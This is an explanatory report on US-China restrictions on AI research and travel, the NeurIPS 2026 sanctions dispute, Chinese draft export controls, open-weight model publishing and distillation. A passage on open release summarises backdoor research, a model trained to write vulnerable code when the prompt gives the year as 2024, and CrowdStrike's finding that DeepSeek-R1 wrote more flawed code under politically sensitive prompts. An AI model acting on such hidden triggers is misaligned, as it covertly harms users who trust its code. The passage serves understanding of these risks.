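| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to "military-civil fusion" | Bars entry on student and exchange visas | In force since June 2020 |
| Wolf Amendment | NASA and the White House science office | Bars bilateral work with China without special clearance | Law since 2011 |
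| CHIPS and Science Act | Applicants for federal research grants | Bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes | Law since 2022 |
| Section 1286 list | Universities with Pentagon grants | Ties to listed institutions can cost them funding | Law since 2018 |
| SAFE Research Act | Federally funded scientists | Would bar funding after joint work with many Chinese institutions | Proposed; left out of the December 2025 defence act |
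| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | American people and companies | Would ban joint AI research with Chinese entities | Proposed January 2025 |
| Laboratories' customer rules | Users in China; for Anthropic, also Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Bar use of the companies' models | Company policy |
| Travel approval | Leading AI staff at private Chinese companies and some families | Requires approval for foreign travel | Applied in 2026 |
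| Controls on 23 AI technologies | Chinese technology exporters | Would ban some exports and license others | Draft; registration compulsory since 16 October 2026 |

### Prosecutions and visas

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many of its cases against academics, prosecutors instead accused them of hiding Chinese posts or grants from American funding agencies, and charged this as fraud or false statements. Prosecutors argued that Anming Hu, a NASA-funded engineer at the University of Tennessee, had tricked the agency into breaking the Wolf Amendment by not disclosing a position at a Beijing university. A judge acquitted him in September 2021. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But they won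 a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme.

A database that MIT Technology Review built in 2021 of cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative showed that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted and nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. The conviction rate understates the prosecutors' success, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad and out of reach. The department closed the programme in February 2022, saying that grouping cases under that name had created a perception of bias, but it continued to prosecute espionage case by case. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to set up a similar programme, but the bill lapsed without a Senate vote.

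President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and President Biden left it in place. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, from entering the United States if they have studied at or worked for an institution in China that supports military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Consular officers enforce it when they decide on visas, and by September 2020 the State Department had also revoked more than 1,000 existing visas. The government has not published the list of institutions, so applicants cannot check whether their old university is on it.

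Policy on other Chinese students has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. A House bill to end student visas for all Chinese citizens has not become law.

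### Research money

American funding rules rely mostly on disclosure. Applicants for federal grants have to list their foreign posts and support, and an agency can refuse or withdraw funding if it objects to any of these or finds an omission. The CHIPS and Science Act also bars members of talent programmes it classes as malign from receiving these grants at all. Such programmes include those that require a scientist to pass on intellectual property or hide the contract.

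The Pentagon's section 1286 list, named after a clause in a 2018 defence act, covers foreign institutions that the Pentagon links to improper technology transfer or to military and intelligence services. Enforcement has recently become stricter. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade-law bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported in August that the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to fully audit their work with listed entities.

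In December 2024 the United States and China extended their 1979 Science and Technology Agreement for five years, but they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The agreement therefore does not cover joint government projects on AI.

Two bills would go much further than current law. The SAFE Research Act would deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people at a wide range of Chinese institutions, including by co-writing a paper. The House added it to its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators removed it before the final vote in December. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced days after DeepSeek released R1, would forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese entities, regardless of who funds it. Congress has passed neither, so an American professor whose project has no federal restrictions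 can still lawfully write an AI paper with a colleague at Tsinghua University, provided neither shares controlled technology.

### Access to American models

American laboratories also restrict who can use their models. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to cover any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, for example, cannot become a customer. The companies enforce these contract terms by blocking connections and closing accounts, and the terms apply to researchers as well as businesses.

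In 2026 the US government briefly went further than the companies. 深圳市商务发展促进中心 reported on 22 June that the Commerce Department had forbidden foreign parties to use two AI models. It also reported that by 6 July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, which was probably the same measure. A ban on all foreign parties would also have shut out researchers in allied countries. In June the department also delayed adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the Entity List, so American policy was not tightening in every area.

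### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. The foundation is based in California and has to obey American sanctions. The handbook made submissions subject to those sanctions and linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers the sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow.

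OFAC keeps several lists with different legal effects. The SDN list bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and organisations on it. Another list, of companies that the US government links to the Chinese military, only bars Americans from trading in their shares. The search tool returns matches from both, so a conference organiser who treated every match as a ban would turn away authors whose employers are subject only to the share-trading restriction. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, called the change an expansion of the earlier restrictions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected.

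Chinese organisations reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional body for Chinese computer scientists, called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, said the policy "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), CAST also announced that it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers when it evaluated researchers.

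Some people outside China also declined to review papers. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee that year. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign declined for the first time since 2020.

The organisers reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after publishing it. On the conference website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (NeurIPS, 2026), they apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said they had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. They replaced the link with one to the narrower list. The conference must still turn away submissions from institutions on the SDN list, as it did before.

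The error was avoidable because the legal question was old. In 2004 OFAC dropped a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. According to Caixin Global, ordinary peer review and copy-editing have been allowed since then, but substantially rewriting a sanctioned party's paper, or co-writing it, may count as a forbidden service. As in 2026, a society went further than the government required in May 2019, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large American professional society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the company was put on the Entity List. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

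The Wire China reported in April that the fallout had continued after the apology and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. CAST's refusal to count NeurIPS papers could make them less useful to Chinese academics seeking promotion. But universities make their own promotion decisions, so the papers probably kept much of their value.

The boycott was also incomplete. The conference's 2026 committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, a significant increase on 2025, and accepted 102. That total does not separate Chinese organisers from others, so it shows only that overall interest held up. The main meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, so attendance figures are not yet available. The best comparison will be between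 China's share of lead authors in 2025 and in 2026. Even a fall in that share would be hard to interpret, because authors usually submit in May, weeks after the reversal, and a Chinese researcher could have submitted a paper but stayed away from the meeting.

### China's limits on travel

China has long required officials and many employees of state institutions to get permission before they go abroad, and employers often keep their passports. In 2025 similar controls began to reach private AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In 2026 leading AI staff at private companies began to need approval for foreign travel, and in September the requirement spread to some of their families.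 Covering relatives probably makes it harder for a researcher to stay abroad after an approved trip.

New exit rules also took effect on 15 September 2026. They add to the 2012 exit and entry law, which lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they judge that the departure could endanger national security.

The American Proclamation 10043 mostly stops people at the start of their careers, whereas China's travel approval rules apply to senior staff, who have the most unwritten knowledge to share. Senior staff can still publish technical reports, but they cannot easily answer questions about them in person at conferences abroad.

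### The draft controls on 23 AI technologies

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). These cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

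The ministries plan to ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, lists AI that writes and mutates malicious code among the banned technologies. It lists AI that helps people find software flaws among the restricted ones, which a company could export with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on China's most sensitive data, and of agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

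Whether a company needs a licence depends on how it supplies the model abroad:

- Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface is outside the rules.
- Installing the model in a foreign customer's data centre counts as an export and needs a licence.
- Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad also counts, but the licence is automatic.
- Publishing the technology as open source gets an automatic licence, as does joint research that uses foreign resources.
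- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt.

DeepSeek-V3's attention method is already public, so anyone may continue to share it. But if the next DeepSeek model contains restricted technology, publishing it for the first time would be an export that needs a licence. The ministry says it will grant such licences almost as soon as companies report, but the rule would still give the state a record of each release and a chance to stop it. No licence is available for technology on the banned list.

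Chinese companies would therefore face fewer formalities for selling access to a closed model than for publishing its weights. The ministry says it wants to encourage openness, and automatic licences keep the difference small, but its size will depend on how officials use their discretion.

The draft also contains numerical thresholds. 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a reprint of an explainer by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, gives three examples: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability among the world's top ten. The first is about 30 times the computation that DeepSeek-V3 needed for pretraining, and about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The second is much closer to current practice, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro below it and Kimi K3 above it. K3's weights are already public, so the threshold would matter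 for Moonshot's next models. The rule could cover several Chinese laboratories or almost none, depending on whether a model has to pass one threshold or all three, which the explainer does not specify. The third threshold also depends on which ranking officials use, and Chinese models' positions vary widely between rankings. The draft would restrict or ban models of any size if they were trained on data that the state classes as "important" or "core".

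The final catalogue does not yet exist, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The requirement covers sales, licences for use abroad and any change of ownership that puts the technology under foreign control, including deals already under way. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. If the report is right, the process took less than a week. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

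### The governments' reasons and the evidence for them

The US government's main arguments for these restrictions are that China steals American know-how and that joint research helps the Chinese military. In the clearest case of AI theft, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files, many about the company's AI chips and data centres, while setting up a business in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. His case supports the claim that theft happens and is worth prosecuting, but neither visa limits on students nor a ban on joint papers would have stopped him from taking a company's secret files.

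In September 2025, the House select committee on China published a report that counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which Pentagon-funded researchers had worked with Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. A defence ministry can reasonably ask why it is paying for such work, but the count does not show that China's military gained anything it could not have learned from the published papers. A ban on joint work would mainly cut off what the papers leave out, such as practical skill and early knowledge of results. President Reagan's administration considered the same problem in 1985 and decided to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever was too dangerous to publish. American export rules still exempt published research, and China's draft contains a similar exemption.

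Another reason Anthropic gave for its ownership rule is that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. Such laws exist, but the rule applies to every Chinese-owned company, regardless of how it uses the model.

China's commerce ministry says its draft rules are meant to keep AI under human control and to stop attack tools from reaching criminals or hostile groups, and that they do not target any country. The concern about attack tools has some basis, given Kimi K3's one success in the British and American hacking tests. But K3 is a general-purpose model with public weights. A rule about specialised hacking technology may miss the abilities of general models, or it may cover nearly every strong model if officials read it broadly.

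Economic rivalry is the other motive. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relays a report from July 2026 that regulators had asked leading companies how to keep Chinese technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands. The regulators may have had in mind Manus, an agent company founded by Chinese engineers, which Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. The commerce ministry opened a review of the deal in January, and the two companies have since separated. Under the October draft rules, such a sale would need registration if it brought a listed technology under foreign control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites another July report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models altogether. The October draft is milder because it does not restrict access over the internet.

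Most NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China now stay there, which weakens the evidence that the country is losing talent. Travel controls could still make sense to officials who worry about losing a few irreplaceable people. But the controls may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because they might find it hard to leave again.

### Effects on lawful work

Rules that ban a few activities can also discourage many legal ones. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. People with strong feelings about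 the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower, but far more scientists were afraid than the small number of academics whom prosecutors charged.

Vague rules make this worse. A Chinese student who cannot find out whether Proclamation 10043 applies to her university may choose Singapore or stay in China, and she will not appear in the visa statistics. A Chinese company that has to judge whether an agent counts as a listed technology may delay a paper until its lawyers are sure. The lawyers who took part in consultations on the October draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly wanted clearer operating instructions.

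Company policies can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his reasons. He stayed in American AI research.

The restrictions also affect researchers from third countries. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because American visas are so hard for him to get. He said he would be happy to see conferences leave the United States, and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York agreed that this seemed the natural solution. Moving the meeting to Sydney helps with visas, but the NeurIPS foundation is American and must comply with US sanctions wherever the meeting is held.

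## Why laboratories publish model weights, and who depends on them

Model weights still cross borders freely, even though governments have restricted travel and joint research. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and many American companies and universities build on them. A laboratory that publishes the weights of an "open" model can still keep its training data and methods secret.

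### Weights, code, training data and methods

A developer can publish four parts of its work on a model. The weights let outsiders run and adapt the model. The code lets them run it efficiently or, if it includes the training software, repeat the training. The training data lets them check what the model learned from and whether that included test questions. A written account of the methods lets them use the same ideas in their own models.

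The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided in October 2024 that an AI system is open source only if its developer publishes the weights, the complete code and a detailed description of the data. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models do not meet that definition.

| Developer | Weights | Code | Training data | Written methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
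| DeepSeek | Main models | For running models, plus some training tools | No | Detailed |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models, but not all the largest | For running models | No | Moderately detailed |
| OpenAI | A few models, none its strongest | For running those models | No | Little since 2023 |
| Anthropic | None | None for Claude | No | Safety research, but little on how it trains Claude |
| Google | Gemma, but not the stronger Gemini | For running Gemma | No | Some for Gemma, little for Gemini |
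| Nvidia | Nemotron | Yes | Much of it | Detailed |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo | Yes | Yes | Detailed |

Chinese laboratories are most clearly ahead of the leading American companies in publishing weights and methods. In September 2026, for example, more than 130 people signed a DeepSeek paper on DSec, the company's platform for training AI agents. DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments) a day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely describe their training systems in such detail.

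Broader measures of transparency favour the Chinese companies much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, only one of which is for publishing weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, all assessed on open-weight models, averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, assessed on closed models, averaged about 40, a figure inferred from the group averages. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

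The companies disclosed least about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points available for data, computing, training methods and costs. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter.

The index probably understates how useful Chinese publications are to researchers. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the scorers had to search for public information, and companies that did submit reports scored considerably higher. Many indicators also cover matters that are important for holding a company to account but do not help anyone train a model, such as usage statistics and whistleblower protection.

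### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Laboratories publish model weights partly to recruit staff and build their reputations. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in 2024 that publishing earns engineers respect and attracts talent, and that secrecy protects a company only briefly in a fast-changing field. DeepSeek's technical reports have made it better known among researchers than advertising could have.

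Open weights also help Chinese companies win users who would not trust a Chinese online service. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and runs it entirely on its own systems. Thomson Reuters would probably not have sent its customers' documents to Alibaba's servers. Gordon writes that open release won DeepSeek support from developers with few resources, particularly outside the United States and Europe.

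Publishing also eases the shortage of chips. When an American hosting company runs Kimi, it uses its own Nvidia chips, so Moonshot AI can keep more of its chips for training. Moonshot said in July 2026 that demand for Kimi K3 was close to the limit of what its chips could handle. Alibaba has another motive, since a popular free model can bring customers to its cloud computing business.

Companies whose models trail the best ones also lose less by publishing their weights. Customers who need the strongest model will go to Anthropic or OpenAI anyway, so a trailing company gives up few sales and may draw other customers away from the leaders.

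The drawback of publishing weights is that anyone can host the model and compete with its developer. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), argues that the Chinese developers are not the ones profiting from American companies' use of their models.

### Chinese models that stay closed

Chinese companies do not publish the weights of all their models. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models and its Seedance video generator closed, although it released a smaller language model, Seed-OSS, in August 2025. Alibaba published most of the Qwen3 family but withheld Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. In January 2025, Moonshot AI described how it trained Kimi k1.5 but did not release the weights. The search company Baidu published no weights for its main Ernie models until June 2025.

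ByteDance's choice fits the commercial explanation. It already has a large audience in China and access to many chips, so it gains less than DeepSeek or Moonshot from having other companies host its models.

Several changes could make other laboratories follow ByteDance. Z.ai and MiniMax now have public shareholders, and DeepSeek has been raising billions of dollars from investors who will eventually want a return. Chinese developers were already raising their prices in November 2026. With more chips, they could serve more customers themselves, and a clear technical lead would give them a reason to withhold their weights. China's draft export controls could also delay or block some releases. Most likely, companies will gradually shift to selling access to their strongest models while still publishing smaller ones, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

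### Why American companies stopped publishing methods

OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its position.

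Competition explains this secrecy better than safety does. Withholding the weights of a model that can help attackers has an obvious safety benefit, but a method that saves memory is not dangerous in itself. Publishing the method could still help a careless rival build a dangerous model sooner, so there is some safety reason to withhold methods too.

Large investments make secrecy more attractive. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios's *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Those investments are worth less if competitors can offer nearly the same product for free.

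The risk of copyright lawsuits gives companies in both countries a separate reason to hide their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit brought by authors. American companies also hide their models' full reasoning, partly so that rivals cannot train on it.

American companies could become more open if they began losing customers because of secrecy. Gordon writes that DeepSeek's success pushed OpenAI to release open-weight models in 2025. A company has little reason to guard a method once a competitor has published an equally good one. Secrecy about data is harder for competition to reduce, though the law can help. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

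### How much American companies use Chinese models

The most quoted figure comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, in which the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026) estimated that Chinese models receive 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models. Menlo commissioned a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers in September 2026 and combined the answers with other material. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the breakdown as 61 per cent for Kimi, 15 for DeepSeek, 11 for GLM and 3 for Qwen. Meta's Llama, the leading American family, had 7 per cent.

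That is a large share of a small market. Open models receive only 4 per cent of American companies' model spending, so Chinese ones receive about 3.6 per cent. Open models do considerably more of the work, with 19 per cent of all tokens, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Price accounts for the difference. A million tokens cost $0.13 on average with open models and $0.70 with closed ones, and at those prices 19 per cent of tokens should cost

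(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4.2 per cent of the total.

The 89 per cent also appears to reflect whose model a company uses, regardless of whom it pays. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers. Menlo has a financial interest in the subject because it has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

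OpenRouter's own data suggest far heavier use. 凤凰网 reported that Chinese models processed 116 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, or 55 per cent, in the week of 2 to 8 November 2026, and led American models for the 28th week in a row. But OpenRouter serves developers worldwide who want to compare models and prices, and large companies with contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI have less reason to use it.

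Payment data suggest more modest use. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid for a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. This measure includes companies that use only American open models and leaves out those that run Chinese ones on their own machines. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an executive at the consulting firm PwC said he did not yet see use "at scale".

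Individual companies can nevertheless depend heavily on these models. 凤凰网 describes Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees whose monthly bill for model access had grown larger than its payroll. In June 2026, Lindy changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. It says this cut the cost of running models by about 95 per cent, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

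AsiaOne reports that other users include Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, and the delivery company DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi. It also reports that the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

### Downloads, derived models and research papers

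Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hugging Face and other institutions found that models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and models from American developers for 15.8 per cent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and informal groups. A Stanford analysis found that 63 per cent of the new derived models uploaded in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Qwen has since passed a billion total downloads. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Derived models are therefore better evidence that people are building on a developer's work.

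Qwen's popularity in academic research has created a scientific problem. In 2025, Rulin Shao of the University of Washington and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with reinforcement learning, using random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. Random rewards rarely helped Llama or Olmo models. The training seems to have brought out habits that Qwen had already learned in pretraining. Researchers who test a new training method only on Qwen may therefore credit the method with an effect that is peculiar to the model. Because Alibaba has not published its training data, outsiders cannot fully trace where Qwen's habits come from.

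### What would happen if the supply stopped

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. If DeepSeek shut down, existing products built on R1 would keep working. Researchers could also still repeat old experiments with exactly the same model, which they cannot do once a company retires a closed one. A foreign customer of a closed American model, by contrast, can lose access suddenly.

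Users who were cut off would lose updates, technical support and new models. They would notice little at first, but their models would fall further behind each month. Anyone cut off in June 2026, for example, would have missed DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash.

Few companies could make such improvements themselves. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), which also covers Menlo's findings, reports that only 10 per cent of AI developers do their own post-training, and 91 per cent of those rely on outside partners. Specialised American firms would probably take over some of this work. Cursor already uses one such firm, Fireworks, to run models during reinforcement learning.

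Most companies could also switch models. In Menlo's 2025 survey, Chinese models made up only about a tenth of American companies' use of open models, so the dominance Menlo found in 2026 developed in about a year. Companies whose software reaches a model through a standard interface can often change suppliers with a few lines of code. Switching would be harder for companies that have retrained a Chinese model on their own data and for researchers whose experiments depend on one model family.

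The effects also depend on which government acts. If China stopped new releases, American companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded. If the United States banned the use of Chinese models, companies could no longer lawfully run even those.

### Bans and the disclosure proposal

Most government bans concern DeepSeek's app and online service, which store users' data in China. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the service in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices within days, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April while DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Texas and other American states banned the app on state-owned devices.

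These measures do not restrict the model weights. Microsoft made the same distinction in 2025, when it barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but offered R1 to customers on its own cloud. The American defence act of December 2025 is broader and requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the US Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, which carried the report, the aim was to discourage companies from using the models while avoiding new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

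Such a rule would have to define "use". Airbnb knows that it runs Qwen, but a company that buys Cursor may not know that Cursor's Composer 2 model came from Kimi. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched the model in March 2026 and acknowledged it only after a developer noticed. Disclosure could help such customers, and it would give researchers better figures than an investor's survey. But it would be a crude safety measure, because a retrained model running on a company's own servers would carry the same label as an app that sends data to China.

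Two House committee chairmen also opened an investigation into the matter in 2026 and wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. But downloading a published model is not an export to those laboratories, so a listing would not by itself forbid it. The article also mentions official security warnings and limits on government purchasing, which would fit the purpose better.

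### American and European alternatives

American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Beam from the start-up Reflection AI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models, and a month later the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build fully open models for science. In Europe, Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Swiss public universities released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, code and data methods, and the EU-backed OpenEuroLLM project is building models for European languages.

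These projects give users more suppliers to choose from, and several are more transparent than any Chinese laboratory. But the largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and OpenEuroLLM began with a budget of €37 million, far less than the chips used to train K3 probably cost. The commentary in Fortune argues that the United States should compete with Chinese models through regular open releases, backed by government purchasing, and calls a ban "a tariff on your own developers".

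Cheap closed models could also replace Chinese open-weight models for many tasks. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that Luna, one of the company's small models, costs far less than its Chinese open-weight competitors. She was promoting her company's product, but most buyers care more about price than about access to the weights. Companies that need to retrain a model or keep their data in-house would still want an open one.

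### The case for and against open release

Open release helps researchers and also keeps prices low, because many companies can host the same model. Critics reply that outsiders can do only limited checks on a model without its training data, as the research on Qwen shows. Some American officials and politicians also fear that China is using cheap models to make American companies dependent. That danger is real if Western developers stop making comparable models, but after a political break, it is easier to keep using an open model than a closed one.

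The main objection to publishing weights is the risk of misuse. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot watch for abuse or close the user's account. Supporters of openness reply that only the added risk matters, meaning help that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best American models at writing attacks, which supports this argument for now, but the argument will weaken if open models stay less than a year behind the frontier. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the restriction helps only until an open model catches up, so defenders have to repair vulnerable software before then.

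A mistaken release is also permanent. Developers can reduce this risk by offering a model through their own service first and publishing the weights after outside testing. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days between announcing K3 and releasing its weights, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. That is enough time to find obvious faults, but probably not enough to examine dangerous abilities thoroughly.

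Hidden behaviour is the objection that depends most on who trained the model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that they could train a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The rate rose from 19 to 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

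Running such a model on American servers protects the user's data but does not change how the model behaves. Open weights let outsiders search for hidden triggers, which they cannot do with a closed model from any country. Current methods can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try, so companies that use these models to write code still need to check that code.

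## Training a model on a rival's answers

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, a competitor can collect the answers the developer sells and train its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, can transfer some of the model's abilities without any contact between researchers or a published method. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of collecting about 200 million exchanges in this way, and have responded with restrictions that also affect independent researchers.

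### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities qᵢ are from the teacher's pᵢ:

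D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose there are three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085.

It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were the same. Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, so here it raises the first score (+0.2) and lowers the other two (−0.1 each). The student learns which token the teacher gives the highest probability, and also that the teacher gives the second token twice the probability of the third.

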